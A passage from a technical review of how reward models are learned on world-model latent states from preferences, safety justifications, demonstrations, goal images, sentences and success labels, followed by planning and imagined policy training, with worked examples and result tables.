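MoP-RL needed far fewer training runs, but on two of the three tasks it used more runs in total when exploration is included. The saving depends on reusing the dynamics model, for instance to learn several people's preferences. The labels came from a program that skipped close calls and never made mistakes, and the reward model read states or images instead of a world model's latent states. The results are therefore good evidence for MoP-RL's way of choosing clips, but they don't show how well a latent reward model would learn from human answers.

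### A person driving inside the world model

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) produced informative clips more quickly by letting a person drive in the world model. Their method, DROPJ, decodes each predicted latent code into a picture and shows it to the person, who presses an arrow key. The world model then predicts the next code. The person can leave the road on purpose because no real car is involved.

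The world model had the same design as Ha and Schmidhuber's and learned from 600 recordings of a person playing CarRacing, who mostly drove safely but made some mistakes on purpose. The person then drove in ten imagined episodes of about 30 seconds each.

ReQueST's search was much slower on the same task. Each 50-step clip took 3 minutes 14 seconds to compute, so the 75 clips behind its safest model took about four hours, and the labeller had to wait between rounds. The person's clips were also more varied, with a diversity score of 25.6 compared with 14.4 for ReQueST's.

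The person-driven clips clearly saved time, but the evidence that they produced a better driver is only suggestive. To isolate the effect of the clips, Kazantzidis and colleagues combined them with ReQueST's good, unsafe and neutral labels. The average return was higher than ReQueST's at every number of labels. But in a one-sided test between the best model of each kind, the difference had p = 0.0605, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and the grass rates (the share of steps on grass or kerb) did not differ at all.

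A person can only do this if the world model runs fast enough and stays coherent, which is becoming possible well beyond simple games. The Decoder reports that DreamDojo, a robot world model pre-trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video, runs at 10 frames per second for over a minute and lets a person control the imagined robot through a virtual-reality headset.

### Asking whether each clip is safe

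DROPJ's reward model has the form r([h, z], a), so it reads the full latent state and the action. The labeller compares pairs of 20-step clips drawn at random from the imagined driving. Before asking for a preference, DROPJ asks whether each clip is safe, and it converts the answers into a label:

| Left clip safe? | Right clip safe? | Preferred clip | Label μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not asked | 1 |
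| No | Yes | Not asked | 0 |
| No | No | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Left | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Right | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Equal | 0.5 |

Kazantzidis and colleagues call the safety answer a justification because it gives the reason for the choice. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a faster safe clip should score about 1.10 more than a slower safe one, while the gap between a safe clip and an unsafe one has no upper limit.

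The extra questions took little time. The table includes two simpler versions that use the same person-driven clips, one with plain comparisons and one that also allows ties.

| Method | Seconds per label | Labels for best model | Minutes of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 1.66 | 3,675 | 102 |
| Person-driven clips, three classes | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 |
| Plain comparisons | 7.09 | 500 | 59 |
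| Comparisons with ties | 7.36 | 500 | 62 |
| DROPJ | 7.88 | 500 | 66 |

After the first 20 minutes of labelling, all three kinds of comparison led to considerably higher returns than class labels did for the same labelling time. Only the safety answers clearly reduced driving on grass.

DROPJ drives the real car with model predictive control (MPC). It imagines 15 action sequences of 15 steps each, executes the first four actions of the best one and plans again. The car slowed down for bends. Cars trained on other comparisons often failed to slow down and slid onto the grass or spun. Kazantzidis and colleagues scored the results with 10 points for each new tile and −1 for leaving the road. When a second labeller answered all the DROPJ comparisons, the resulting model had a return of 2,086 ± 255 with no driving on grass. The original labeller's model had a similar return (p = 0.677).

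By comparison, a standard agent that learned from the true rewards in the real game scored about 2,800, but spent about 50,000 training steps on the grass. Comparisons with ties came close to that return in some episodes, although the difference was still significant (p = 0.0376). The other tests, each on the best model of every method over ten trials, gave these p-values:

| Comparison with DROPJ | Return | Grass rate |
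|---|---|---|
| Person-driven clips, three classes | 0.0002 | 0.0149 |
| Plain comparisons | 0.1624 | 0.0036 |
| Comparisons with ties | 0.0058 | 0.0215 |

DROPJ had the lower grass rate in every case. It also had a significantly lower return than comparisons with ties, so some of the extra safety came from going slower. These tests measure how the chosen models' performance varies between trials. They give little indication of how much the result would change with another labeller or another round of training, which is why the second labeller's result is valuable.

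### Does safety always take priority?

Beyond their experiments, Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a theorem that reward models learned with safety justifications prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives. (The earlier conference version, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, makes the claim without a proof.) The proof relies on the size of the gradient, |p − μ|. When the reward model rates both clips equally (p = 0.5), a safety label of 1 gives a gradient of 0.5 and a performance label of 0.75 gives 0.25. Safety comparisons therefore influence training more, and Kazantzidis and colleagues conclude from this that the reward model will prioritise safety.

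That conclusion doesn't follow, because the gradient is only larger near p = 0.5. Once the reward model predicts 0.9 for a safety comparison, the gradient there falls to 0.1, which is smaller than the gradient for a performance comparison still near p = 0.5. The total effect also depends on how many comparisons of each type there are.

A more basic problem is that a reward model can fit its training labels well and still lead the planner to choose an unsafe action. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that when one safe clip covers one more tile than another, it gets a label of 0.75, so the reward model learns that a tile is worth 1.10. In the safety comparisons, both clips cover the same number of tiles, and the model learns to subtract 5 for driving on the grass. It then predicts a probability of 0.993 that the person prefers the safe clip, almost exactly the label of 1. If the planner finds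 a shortcut across the grass that gains six extra tiles, the shortcut scores 6 × 1.10 − 5 = 1.6 more than the safe route, so the car drives across the grass.

The labelled pairs can reduce this risk if they include unsafe clips that make much faster progress, because a label of 1 for the slower, safer clip would force a larger penalty. They still can't cover every shortcut. Labelling two unsafe clips as equal also trains the reward model to give the same total to a car with one wheel on the kerb and a car deep in the grass, which gives the planner little help if every available plan is unsafe.

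The experiments with several hazards also contradict a general guarantee. Kazantzidis and colleagues added potholes and other cars to the track and gave each hazard its own weight, which replaces the 1 in the table of labels. The most serious hazard in a pair determines the label. With potholes alone, lowering the performance weight from 1 to 0.75 improved both safety and return. With potholes and cars, the same change reduced collisions with cars but increased driving on grass and into potholes. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that the answers about performance had also been improving safety, because labellers marked down clips in which the car was merely heading towards an obstacle.

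Small changes in a weight could have large effects. When the weights for potholes and cars fell from 1 to 0.98, the agent almost stopped driving on grass but hit more potholes and cars. The Bradley–Terry loss probably explains this. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference in reward between two clips grows, but with a label of 0.98 it is lowest at a difference of only ln 49 ≈ 3.9. When the weight for cars was too low, collisions also pushed the agent into potholes it might otherwise have avoided.

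An engineer who needs safety to come first can treat it as a constraint instead of giving it a larger reward. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) combines preferences and safety labels in a constrained optimisation problem. But the method learns a policy directly, so it produces no reward model for a planner to use.

### Wrong labels, fewer recordings and new colours

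DROPJ tolerates some kinds of error much better than others. When Kazantzidis and colleagues randomly changed 60 per cent of the answers about pairs of safe clips, DROPJ lost a little return but still kept the car on the road. The versions without safety answers got much worse. The soft labels explain the difference, because a wrong answer about two safe clips can only move DROPJ's label between 0.25 and 0.75, rather than between 0 and 1.

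Errors about unsafe clips did far more damage. DROPJ was somewhat robust when up to 10 per cent of those answers were wrong, but it broke down beyond 15 per cent. Where both labellers gave an answer, they disagreed on 2 per cent of the pairs with an unsafe clip, well below this level, and on 23 per cent of the others. However, the artificial errors were random, while a person's errors can be systematic. The second labeller tended to accept driving close to the edge of the road, and the car trained using those judgements drove there slightly more often.

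The world model could also be surprisingly poor. Kazantzidis and colleagues retrained it on fewer recordings and repeated the driving and labelling:

| Recordings | World model | Real driving |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Little further improvement from more data | Full performance |
| 25 | Could barely reproduce bends | Slightly worse with DROPJ, clearly worse without safety answers |
| 10 | Could not support planning | Only trivial driving |

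The car trained on 25 recordings could still take bends, probably because the planner looks only 15 steps ahead and restarts from a real frame every four steps. The obstacle track needed more recordings, so 25 may not be enough for much beyond simple tasks.

Changes to the real track gave mixed results. The car coped with driving in the opposite direction and with a wider road. On a narrower road, DROPJ kept trying to stay on the tarmac, while the version without safety answers could not. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass made little difference, but changing both made performance much worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to associate grey with staying on the road and green with danger. No comparison in the training data could have corrected this, because the road was always grey and the grass always green.

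Varying the colours in the original recordings is the simplest remedy. A labeller's reasons could also help if the reward model used their content. DROPJ uses the reason only to set the strength of the label, so an answer of "unsafe" doesn't identify which part of the picture made the clip unsafe. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, 2026) describes a method that ties preferences to reasons stated in language, such as avoiding collisions. The method improved reward accuracy by up to 1.5 times when test conditions differed from training.

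### What labellers cannot judge

A labeller can only judge what the decoded video shows, which is sometimes unintelligible. In Rahtz and colleagues' arena, apples faded in and out, and whole scenes sometimes dissolved into patches of colour. They told contractors to draw a value of 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening, and to treat a half-visible apple as absent. Such rules keep the labels consistent, but a reward model trained on those labels also learns that a blurred scene is neutral, even if the agent has just walked off the edge.

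DROPJ lets the labeller skip unclear pairs instead. Out of 600 pairs, both labellers skipped 172, and only one skipped another 38. Some of these pairs showed hallucinations (things the world model had invented), and others were ambiguous. Skipping avoids false labels, but it leaves the reward model untrained on states that the planner may imagine again, so its predictions there are unconstrained. Skipping also removed every pair in which one car was leaving the grass and the other was driving onto it, so the reward model never learned directly that returning to the road is better than leaving it. Recording the reason for each skip would at least show whether the engineer should improve the world model or the questions.

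Information in h is harder to deal with because DROPJ's decoder produces images from z alone, so the labeller can't tell from the video that anything is missing. In the earlier example of the tile that gives a reward only once, a 20-step clip of a second visit looks the same as one of a first visit, so the labeller gives both the same answer. The reward model takes h as input, so it could in principle distinguish the two visits, but these labels don't train it to do so.

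DROPJ's labellers could hardly see the tiles, so the person giving class labels judged whether a step had reached a new tile by looking at whether the car was accelerating and whether the next bend was getting closer. This works in ordinary racing, because a car that keeps moving forward keeps reaching new tiles, but it would fail for a car that circles over old ones. DROPJ also worked slightly better when the engineers cleared h every 50 steps, which would erase any long record of visited tiles.

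There is also the opposite risk, that a number in h matches the labeller's choices by chance. DROPJ's reward model has 256 inputs from h, 32 from z and three for the action, but its labels come from about 500 comparisons. Nobody could notice such a match by watching the video. Training another reward model on z alone, with the same labels, would be an easy way to check whether h helps predict new comparisons.

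A decoder that also reads h, like Dreamer's, still learns to reproduce camera frames, so it can't show the labeller a fact that the frames leave out. The labeller needs that fact in a visible form, such as a small map of visited tiles or a summary of what happened before the clip. The world model can learn to predict the fact, much as Informed Dreamer does, if a simulator or an extra sensor supplied it during recording. If no sensor recorded the fact, the labeller can only judge by appearance. For example, a person watching the pan of wax through an ordinary camera would have to guess the wax's temperature.

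People also can't see what happens after a clip ends. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that they compare the rewards inside the two clips, but a person who sees a car speeding towards a pothole will probably mark the clip down even if it ends before the car gets there. The fitted reward then includes part of the expected future reward, which the value function is supposed to estimate. A planner that adds up such rewards may count the same danger at each step of the approach and then stay further away than necessary. In the obstacle experiments, the car sometimes drove onto the grass to keep its distance from a pothole, although the weights given to each hazard may also explain this. Longer clips would show more of the outcome, but they take longer to watch and give an imperfect world model more time to go wrong.

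## Fitting the reward model to demonstrations, goals and language

Without recorded rewards or judged clips, an engineer can still derive a reward on latent states from recordings of an expert doing the task, a picture of the finished result or a sentence that describes it. In several of the methods below, the reward is a fixed formula with no trainable parameters, so its quality depends on how well the latent space places similar situations close together.

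### Matching an expert's latent states

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the current observation. Expert recordings contain few mistakes, so a policy trained on them to drive a car steers badly once the car drifts towards the grass, and the car drifts further. In *DITTO*, DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues (2023) point out that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length.

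A world model lets the agent practise recovering in imagination. DITTO converts the demonstrations into latent states, starts an imagined run from one of them, and rewards the agent at every step for being close to where the expert was at that step. With s again standing for the pair (h, z), the reward is

$$r_t = \frac{s^E_t \cdot s^\pi_t}{\max\left(\lVert s^E_t\rVert, \lVert s^\pi_t\rVert\right)^2}$$

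where E marks the expert and π the agent. Suppose a latent state has only two numbers and the expert's is (3, 4). An agent at (3, 4) gets a reward of 1, and one at (4, −3) gets 0. An agent at (6, 8) gets 0.5, although the angle between the two vectors is zero and cosine similarity, the more common measure, would give it 1. DeMoss and colleagues found that their version worked better than either cosine similarity or ordinary distance.

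The DITTO experiments used five Atari games, with 4 to 1,000 expert episodes, imagined runs of 15 steps and no practice in the real games. DITTO matched or exceeded the expert's average score in all five. The world model needed a separate set of 1,000 recorded episodes, but recordings from a much weaker player gave similar results, probably because they covered the same situations.

This reward has a weakness: it compares the agent's whole state with the expert's at the same time step. A car that follows the expert's line perfectly but one step late loses reward at every step. DITTO's reward also falls if a rival car in the imagined future moves differently from the one in the demonstration, even though the agent can't control the rival. DeMoss and colleagues describe a version that compares the agent with the nearest expert state from any time, but the search takes a lot of computation.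 That version would tolerate a late car, but unless it also compared actions, it could reward a car for never leaving the start line, because the expert was once stationary there too.

### Training a discriminator

An alternative is to learn which differences from the expert matter. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, train a discriminator, a classifier D that estimates the probability that a latent state and action came from the expert and not from the agent's imagined driving. Their method, V-MAIL, minimises

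$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[-\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\left[-\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

and uses log D as the reward. If the expert visits a situation three times as often as the agent does, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.75 and the reward is −0.29. If the agent visits it nine times as often as the expert, the output is 0.1 and the reward is −2.30. The policy therefore moves towards what the expert does more of, the discriminator trains on the new behaviour, and the two keep alternating.

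In the car-racing game, V-MAIL came close to the expert after about 200,000 real steps, using 10 demonstrations. The more striking experiment tested transfer to a new task. Rafailov and colleagues trained a world model while a simulated walker learned to stand and run, and while a robotic hand learned to turn a screw. They then supplied 10 demonstrations of a new task, fine-tuned the world model with them, and trained a new discriminator and policy entirely in imagination. The scores are percentages of the expert's return:

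| Method | Walking | Turning the screw |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 26.8 | 8.3 |
| Policy from the most similar old task | 21.3 | 5.6 |
| V-MAIL, no new practice | 92.7 | 97.9 |
| V-MAIL, with practice on the new task | 98.2 | 102.3 |

This is good evidence that one world model can support several reward models, but the new tasks were close to the old ones. Walking lies between standing and running, and the hand had already turned a three-pronged screw both ways and a four-pronged one in the opposite direction.

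Rafailov and colleagues also bound how far the agent's return can fall short of the expert's. If R is the largest possible reward, TV is the total variation distance between the situations that the expert visits in reality and those that the agent visits in imagination, and α is the world model's largest one-step error on the same kind of scale, the gap is at most

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV} + \frac{\alpha R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

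With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the second term is 100R, the most any policy could earn, so this bound is no better for certifying a system than Subramanian and colleagues' bound.

Discriminators have a reputation for unstable training. One cause is that the discriminator keeps training to score the agent below the expert even after the agent has matched the expert, so it ends up relying on accidental differences between them. DeMoss and colleagues built a discriminator version of their own agent, and this version collapsed twice on Ms. Pac-Man, although it was much more stable than earlier attempts without a world model. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023), which presents a competing method without a dynamics model, reports that learning V-MAIL's world model takes extra time and can make training unstable in some environments.

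V-MAIL's discriminator compares the expert's posterior latent states with the agent's prior (imagined) states, which introduces an accidental difference between the two groups. If imagined states are slightly blurrier or drift over time, the discriminator can separate the groups without learning anything about driving. DITTO compares the same two kinds of state. An engineer can check for this problem by replaying the expert's actions in the world model and scoring the resulting imagined states, which should score about as well as the originals.

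### Using the learned reward to correct a policy

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, train their reward model on real recordings of both the expert and the agent, so both groups consist of posterior states. The loss is the agent's average score minus the expert's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\left[\hat r(s)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\hat r(s)\right]$$

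Minimising this loss raises the scores of expert-like states and lowers those of other states. The loss doesn't limit how large the scores can grow, so SAILOR adds a penalty on how steeply the score changes between nearby states. It also updates the reward model once for every 100 updates to the world model, and blocks the reward gradient from reaching the latent state.

SAILOR keeps a policy trained by behaviour cloning and uses the reward model to correct it while the robot is working. The policy proposes the next eight actions. A planner tries hundreds of small changes to the proposal, uses the world model to predict the resulting latent states, scores them with the reward model and executes the first action of the best plan. If the proposed actions would make the gripper miss the handle, the predicted states are unlike anything in the demonstrations and score low, so the planner chooses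 a corrected plan.

On 12 simulated tasks with a robot arm, SAILOR beat the cloned policy at every number of demonstrations tested. On the tasks where Jain and colleagues collected up to 200 demonstrations, the cloned policy stopped improving at about 100 and still did worse than a SAILOR agent trained on 5 to 10 times fewer. A method that trained a policy on a similar learned reward without a world model also did worse than SAILOR, even with five times as much practice.

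Jain and colleagues also tested whether a larger search would expose flaws in the reward model. Performance did not drop when the planner considered 2,048 candidates instead of the 256 used in training. This is encouraging, but every candidate is a correction to the cloned policy's plan, so most stay close to familiar behaviour. The method also requires 100,000 to 500,000 steps of practice in the environment per task. At ten steps a second, 500,000 steps would take a real robot arm about 14 hours, including the failures that the reward model needs as examples.

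### Distance to a goal image

A goal image needs no expert. The engineer photographs the finished scene, encodes the picture and has the planner look for actions that bring the imagined latent state close to that encoding. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, use the squared distance at the end of the imagined run as the cost, and *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses the sum of absolute differences:

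$$C_{\text{DINO-WM}} = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2 \qquad C_{\text{V-JEPA 2}} = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here z_g is the encoded goal image, and the reward is the negative of the cost. Both methods use a frozen encoder from a large pretrained vision model. The latent code is a grid of feature vectors, one per image patch, and the dynamics model takes recent codes as input instead of carrying a memory state.

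In Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into a target position, DINO-WM succeeded in 90 per cent of 50 trials using a grid of vectors for each image. With a single vector for the whole image, taken from the same vision model, it succeeded in 44 per cent, presumably because the vector lost the block's exact position. A DreamerV3 world model trained on the same recordings without rewards reached 30 per cent. DINO-WM's success rate fell to 34 per cent when the block had a shape that was absent from the world model's training data.

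V-JEPA 2 controlled real robot arms in two laboratories that were absent from its training data. Its dynamics model learned from under 62 hours of robot video with no labels for task or success. The comparison is with Octo, a robot policy fine-tuned by behaviour cloning, and each figure averages 20 trials:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
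| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For picking and placing, the planner needed images of the object in the gripper and near its destination, as well as an image of the final result. It switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. The paper acknowledges that doing the task without the extra images requires planning further ahead, where prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows rapidly.

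Another reason may be that the arm takes up more of the image than the cup. V-JEPA 2 divides each frame into 256 patches. Suppose the arm covers 40 of them and the cup 2, and every mismatched patch counts equally. Moving the arm to its final pose without the cup then removes 95 per cent of the mismatch. Adding an intermediate image of the cup in the gripper makes the grasp the immediate goal.

### Near in latent space, far in the world

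Latent distance measures how differently the encoder represents two situations. This can differ greatly from how long it takes to get from one to the other. Suppose a robot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and the latent state is its position. The robot stands at (0, 0) and the goal is at (2, 0). A wall fills the column between them, except for a door at (1, 5). The latent distance to the goal is 2, but the shortest path takes 12 moves.

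| Position | Squared latent distance | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), start | 4 | 12 |
| (0, 5), beside the door | 29 | 7 |
| (1, 5), in the doorway | 26 | 6 |
| (2, 4), past the door | 16 | 4 |
| (2, 0), goal | 0 | 0 |

The start is the second-closest position to the goal in the table by latent distance, but the farthest by steps. Every route to the goal first increases the latent distance. The first position with a lower latent distance than the start is (2, 1), which is 11 steps away, so a planner with a horizon of 10 leaves the robot at the start, facing the wall.

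A long enough search can solve this problem when the detour is short. DINO-WM, for example, succeeded in 96 per cent of trials in an environment with a wall and a door. Longer detours require intermediate goals, as in V-JEPA 2, or a better measure of distance.

One such measure is the number of steps itself. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict how many steps separate two latent states, and uses minus the prediction as the reward. The training target is c/T for two states c steps apart in a recorded sequence of length T, and 1, the maximum, for two states from different recordings.

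In the example with the wall, an accurate prediction of the distance to the goal would fall with every step towards the door. But the training targets can be misleading. Suppose two states are really four steps apart, and the training data contains them once in the same 50-step sequence and three times in separate recordings. The target is 0.08 in the first case and 1 in each of the other three, so the best single prediction is the average, 0.77, or about 38 steps. The targets also count the steps that the recorded agent took, so if the agent wandered, the goal looks farther away than it is.

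### From a sentence to a latent state

Wang and colleagues developed their measure for goals given in words. Vision-language models convert both videos and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, and place a sentence's embedding near those of the videos it describes. A world model's latent states are in a different space, so another network has to translate between the two spaces.

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) trains a network called the connector to predict latent states from video embeddings, without using any text. The training data are eight-frame clips from the agent's own recordings, each paired with its embedding and the corresponding latent states. At test time, the engineer types "walk", and the connector produces a short sequence of target states. Because a sentence's embedding never exactly matches that of a corresponding video, another network,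 the aligner, first moves it closer. The aligner learns to do this from video embeddings with added noise.

The reward is the cosine similarity between the imagined state and the target, after both have passed through g, the first layer of the decoder:

$$r = \cos\left(g(z^{\text{imagined}}),\, g(z^{\text{target}})\right)$$

GenRL averaged 0.80 over 14 walking, running and kitchen tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert. A version that translated in the opposite direction, from latent states to embeddings, averaged 0.70. GenRL was weaker on some kitchen tasks whose goal is a still scene, because its targets tended to keep moving slightly. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt, but the engineer can decode the target states into video and check that they match the prompt before training anything. This quick check would catch many bad rewards.

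FOUNDER changes two things. It translates the sentence into a single goal state that includes h as well as z, whereas GenRL compares codes that each describe one frame. It also replaces cosine similarity with the predicted number of steps. Wang and colleagues tested the methods on 19 tasks:

| Task | GenRL | FOUNDER with cosine reward | FOUNDER with predicted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 0.81 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
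| Walker, walk | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen, burner | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| All 19 tasks | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

With the cosine reward, FOUNDER could stand but hardly walk or run. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to reward hacking. A likely explanation is that a single goal state for running mostly describes a pose, so an agent can score well by holding a similar pose without going anywhere. Predicting steps fixed the problem for FOUNDER, but when Wang and colleagues added it to GenRL, the average stayed about the same, at 0.59. It also made FOUNDER worse at the kitchen burner task, which only requires matching a still scene.

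### Labels for success

If the recordings show which attempts succeeded, the engineer can train a classifier and use its estimated probability of success as the reward. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *World-Env*, label every frame according to whether the robot has finished the task by then. Their classifier has the form

$$\hat r_t = \sigma\left(f(x_{1:t}, \text{instruction})\right)$$

where σ squeezes the output into the range from 0 to 1, and f is a small network on top of a frozen vision-language model that reads the imagined video. An imagined attempt ends when the output passes 0.5, which also teaches the robot to stop once it has finished.

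Starting from a policy trained on five demonstrations per task, practice in the world model raised average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, from 74.85 to 79.6 per cent. Most of the gain came from tasks that varied the object, where success rose from 74.2 to 86.6 per cent. On long tasks, it barely changed, from 57.0 to 57.8 per cent. The labels came partly from the simulator's success test, which isn't available in a real kitchen. A classifier's false positives also do more harm once a policy trains against them.

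World-Env has to generate video before it can score anything. DiWA, another 2025 method for improving a robot policy offline, scores success on the world model's latent states instead.

### What each source leaves unspecified

| Source | What the engineer must supply | What remains unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Expert recordings, plus broad recordings or practice for the world model | Which parts of the behaviour matter, and what to do where the expert never went |
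| Goal image | A picture of the finished scene, from the same camera position | The route, its side effects and anything outside the picture |
| Sentence | A prompt, and a vision-language model that understands the scene | Anything the prompt doesn't mention |
| Success labels | Examples of both success and failure | How the agent succeeds |

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and a glass stands in the way. If the goal image doesn't include the glass, the planner isn't penalized for knocking it to the floor. If the image does include it, breaking the glass changes only a few patches, so the planner may still choose a plan that breaks it if the rest of the image matches the goal better. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2 score only the last imagined state, so they miss any harm that isn't visible in that state. The instruction "Put the cup on the shelf" doesn't cover the glass either, nor does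 a label that records only whether the cup arrived.

Demonstrations work better here, because an expert moves the cup around the glass without being told to. A discriminator can learn from this that states with a broken glass are unlike the expert's. But if no glass was on the table during the demonstrations, they don't show how to treat one.

Any of these rewards can include a penalty for damage, perhaps learned from human judgements of imagined accidents. The size of the penalty is easier to choose when the planner mainly minimizes the number of steps to the goal. A penalty of 20 steps for breaking the glass means that the planner will accept a detour of up to 20 steps to avoid it. Latent distance has no such unit, and its scale can change whenever the engineer replaces the encoder, so a penalty that was large enough to protect the glass may become too small.

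## Choosing actions by search or by training a policy in imagination

A reward model scores imagined futures, but the agent still needs a way to find actions that lead to high scores. It can search for them at every step, or it can train a policy on imagined futures beforehand and follow that policy in the real environment.

### Searching at every step

DROPJ drives using model predictive control (MPC), which executes only the start of the best imagined plan and then plans again from the latest real observation. A wrong forecast for the tenth step therefore does harm only if it changes what the agent does now.

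The simplest search method is random shooting. The planner draws 1,000 action sequences at random, adds up the predicted rewards along each, and executes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. This method works poorly for long plans. If a random action is good enough half the time and a plan needs 12 good actions in a row, only one random plan in 4,096 qualifies, so a batch of 1,000 has about a 22 per cent chance of containing one.

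The cross-entropy method improves the batch over several rounds. Hafner and colleagues used these settings for PlaNet:

1. Give every action in a 12-step plan its own Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and spread 1.
2. Draw 1,000 action sequences from these distributions.
3. Run each sequence through the world model once and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals, and refit each Gaussian's mean and spread to them.
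5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, execute the mean of the first action.

Suppose the plan were a single steering angle and the planner drew −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. If 0.5 and 0.9 scored best, the new Gaussian would have a mean of 0.7 and a spread of about 0.28, so the next draws would cluster around a gentle turn. In a longer plan, a sequence can be kept if it has more good actions than most, even if some of its actions are bad. The refitted means gradually combine what the kept sequences share.

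Averaging the highest-scoring plans can produce a bad plan when two different plans are equally good. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean plan leads straight into it. More rounds usually settle the search on one side, but the planner still executes a mean that it has never scored. PlaNet also resets the Gaussians after every real observation so that an early choice doesn't constrain later searches.

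On all six of PlaNet's control tasks, the cross-entropy method beat random shooting. The comparison is less clean than it looks, because random shooting scored 1,000 sequences per decision and the cross-entropy method scored 10,000. A more informative test replaced the learned world model with the true simulator and kept the same planner:

| Task | PlaNet | Same planner, true simulator |
|---|---|---|
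| Cartpole, swing up | 821 | 850 |
| Reacher | 832 | 964 |
| Cheetah, run | 662 | 656 |
| Finger, spin | 700 | 825 |
| Cup, catch | 930 | 993 |
| Walker, walk | 951 | 994 |

Errors in the learned dynamics and rewards probably explain most of the gap on Reacher and Finger. On Cheetah there was no gap, and the search was the limit. Changing the planner's settings there, still with the true simulator, produced scores from 132 to 837. A horizon of about 8 steps was best, and 6 was too short. Much longer horizons lowered the score, even though every prediction was correct, because the planner had too many possible plans to search.

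### A value function at the end of the plan

PlaNet gives no weight to anything after its horizon. In the earlier example of the bend, a planner that looked two steps ahead chose full throttle, because the grass came on the third step. Adding an estimate of the later return fixes this:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r(z_k, a_k) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

Here Q is a value function that takes an action as well as a state. Suppose it correctly values the remaining steps at 1.9 after braking and −0.19 after full throttle. With γ = 0.9, braking scores 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 1.9 ≈ 2.54 and full throttle scores 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × 0.19 ≈ 1.75. The planner got the same totals by looking four steps ahead.

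*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) plans this way with a horizon of only three steps. Its reward model takes a latent code and an action as input, and its world model has no decoder. In each of six rounds, the planner scores 512 action sequences, including 24 from a learned policy. It refits its Gaussians to the best 64, giving higher-scoring sequences more weight. Unlike PlaNet, it starts each search from the previous solution, shifted by one step.

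With such a short horizon, most of the estimated return comes from the value function. TD-MPC2 uses γ = 0.99 on the DeepMind Control Suite, so if rewards are constant, the three scored steps account for about 3 per cent of the return. The first version of the algorithm, in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), started with a one-step horizon and lengthened it gradually during early training, because model errors would otherwise have dominated the plans.

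TD-MPC2 outperformed DreamerV3 and other agents across 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for every task. On a task of picking up 74 different household objects, it succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, while the others failed to learn with the same amount of practice. In most of the tasks, the agents received positions and speeds directly. On ten tasks with camera images, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 performed about equally well.

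TD-MPC2's value function estimates the return from following the learned policy after a plan ends, but the agent will keep planning instead. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a performance gap between that policy and the planner, so the value function can estimate the return from behaviour that the agent won't follow.

### Training a policy on imagined trajectories

Dreamer generates imagined trajectories during training. For each update, Hafner and colleagues take 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps and infer the latent state at every step. From each of these 2,500 states, the world model predicts 15 steps ahead, with the current policy choosing the actions. The reward model predicts the rewards for the imagined states, and the value function estimates the rewards that follow. The update then trains the value function to predict the resulting returns and the policy to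 increase them. After every 100 updates of the whole agent, Dreamer collects one real episode and adds it to the recordings.

Starting from real latent states keeps imagination close to situations the agent has met. It also lets the agent practice the middle and end of a task without imagining the earlier steps.

The returns are λ-returns, whose formula appeared with the prediction of episode endings. They mix the value function's estimate at each step with the rewards predicted further on. Take three imagined steps with rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and let γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8. Suppose the value function gives 4, 6 and 5 for the states reached after the first, second and third steps, and the episode continues throughout. The calculation runs backwards:

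$$
\begin{aligned}
R_3 &= 10 + 0.9 \times 5 = 14.5\\
R_2 &= 0 + 0.9 \times (0.2 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 14.5) = 11.52\\
R_1 &= 0 + 0.9 \times (0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 11.52) \approx 9.01
\end{aligned}
$$

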